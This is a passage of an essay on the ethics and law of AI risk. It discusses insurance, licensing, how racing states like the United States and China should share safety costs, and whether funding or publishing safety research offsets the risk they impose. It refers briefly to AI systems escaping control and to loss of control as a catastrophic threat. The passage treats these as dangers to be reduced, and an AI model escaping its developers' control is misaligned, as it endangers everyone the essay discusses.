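Governments could also require developers to buy insurance. An insurer would want to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. As Tran reports, some insurers are already trying out policies for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes, and for nuclear accidents the state often pays once the losses exceed what private insurers cover. But an insurer cares only about the claims it might have to pay. If its policy is capped at $10 billion, it would pay no more for a catastrophe that killed everyone than for a $10 billion accident.

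Some of the precautions these schemes encourage would also make extinction less likely, because a company that can stop its systems from escaping at all will also prevent the worst escapes. A government has to address the remaining danger by refusing to license projects that are too dangerous, rather than by relying on payments. The 2001 articles would allow it to refuse.

### Who can afford it

Licences, inspections and safety research cost money before anyone knows who would have caused a disaster. Under the ability to pay principle, rich countries should cover most of this cost, because an unavoidable burden should fall where it does the least damage. A bill for $1 billion would be a tiny share of annual government spending in the United States but a large share in Malawi.

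But a rich country may have done nothing to cause the danger, so if ability to pay were the main rule, the rest of the world would be subsidising the race. Suppose countries split the cost of the $10 billion safety programme according to the size of their economies. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world economy and China about a sixth, so together they would pay around $4.2 billion. Countries that aren't in the race would pay the other $5.8 billion. When the two racers instead split the cost by averaging their responsibility for the risk, each paid $5 billion.

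The principle works better as a fallback. Caney uses it for costs that he can't fairly assign to polluters, and AI will have such costs too, such as defending hospitals against criminals who use old models that anyone can download. It also applies when a racer refuses to pay. Norway might reasonably help fund urgent safety work and argue later about who should reimburse it.

Climate law's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities takes account of both a state's responsibility and its ability to act. The International Court of Justice applied the principle to due diligence, so a state's duties depend partly on its means. The International Law Commission took a similar view in 2001, but added that even a poor state still has some duties, including monitoring dangerous activities in its territory.

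For AI, all states could share a duty to find out who runs large data centres on their territory and to report serious accidents to each other. The United States and China would have further duties, such as testing the most capable models, sharing methods of keeping them under control and paying for inspectors in countries that can't afford them. The treaty would have to group countries by their AI capabilities rather than use the lists in the climate treaties, which put China with the developing countries.

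A poorer country could fairly pay less for safety while following equally strict rules. If Kenya can't afford to inspect an advanced data centre, others should send inspectors.

### Cancelling a risk

Someone who flies to Rome can pay to remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as her flight emits. Broome holds that if the full amount is removed, she harms nobody, because the air contains no more of the gas than if she had stayed at home. If she gave the money to a hospital instead, she might save more lives than her flight puts at risk, but she would still have endangered the people whom the extra warming affects.

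The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask more generally whether offsetting can justify imposing risks. They consider cases where one act would impose an unacceptable risk on its own, but a second act reduces risk by the same amount. They think doing both is sometimes, but not always, permissible.

For example, a factory might add a chimney near a village and fit filters to its old chimneys, so that the villagers never breathe more smoke than before. This seems acceptable. But if a man likes to drive past a school at 100 kilometres an hour, and pays for a crossing guard who makes the children as safe overall as they were before, their parents would still want him to slow down. The filters stop the extra smoke from reaching anyone, whereas the guard makes the road safer in general but leaves the children exposed to the man's car whenever he passes. He could also pay for the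 guard and drive slowly.

Funding safety research doesn't offset a racing state's risk if the research only makes the state's own models safer, just as good brakes don't offset a driver's speeding. The research reduces the risk the state imposes, which is good, but the state is still responsible for whatever risk is left.

Publishing the research is more promising, because it could make the rival's models safer too. Suppose the United States adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe by racing, and takes one percentage point off the risk from China's models by publishing its methods. Everyone's chance of dying is then the same as if it had done neither. Because loss of control threatens everyone, this offset also protects the same people that racing endangers, which offsets often fail to do.

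It is hard to show that a state's safety research removes as much risk as its AI development adds, because nobody can measure risk directly, as engineers can measure carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide also does its damage over centuries, so removing it a year late makes little difference, whereas a safety method that arrives a year late may be useless. And some safety research makes AI more useful, which could speed up the race it was meant to offset.

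A state also can't count work it already owed as an offset. A factory owner who is legally required to fit filters can't use them to justify another chimney. If the no-harm rule or ordinary morality already requires the United States to share basic safety methods, only what it does beyond that could offset the danger of racing.

Funding defences abroad is a better way to offset narrower harms. If a new model makes attacks on Kenyan hospitals more likely, its developer's government could pay to fix the hospitals' software before the release. The people put at risk would then face about the same chance of such an attack as before. Experts could check much of this by testing the hospitals' systems. The repairs would do almost nothing against a loss of control, though, so the government would still have to deal with that danger separately.

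Saving lives in some unrelated way would be much cheaper. A 0.1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. If a government could save a life for $5,000 by handing out mosquito nets, and could find enough lives to save at that price, it would need $41 billion to save as many people. That is about a seventh of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Some utilitarians might accept this trade, but a Norwegian would get only the added risk, and even a mother in Malawi whose child slept under one of the nets could say that it gave nobody the right to risk the child's life.

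An offset is easier to defend if the people in danger help choose it. Suppose the United States asked Kenya what protection it wanted, paid for it before releasing the model, and let Kenyan experts check that it worked. Kenya still could not stop the release, so this would fall short of consent. But the United States would have to explain the danger to the people who face it, and would find out whether they thought the protection was enough.
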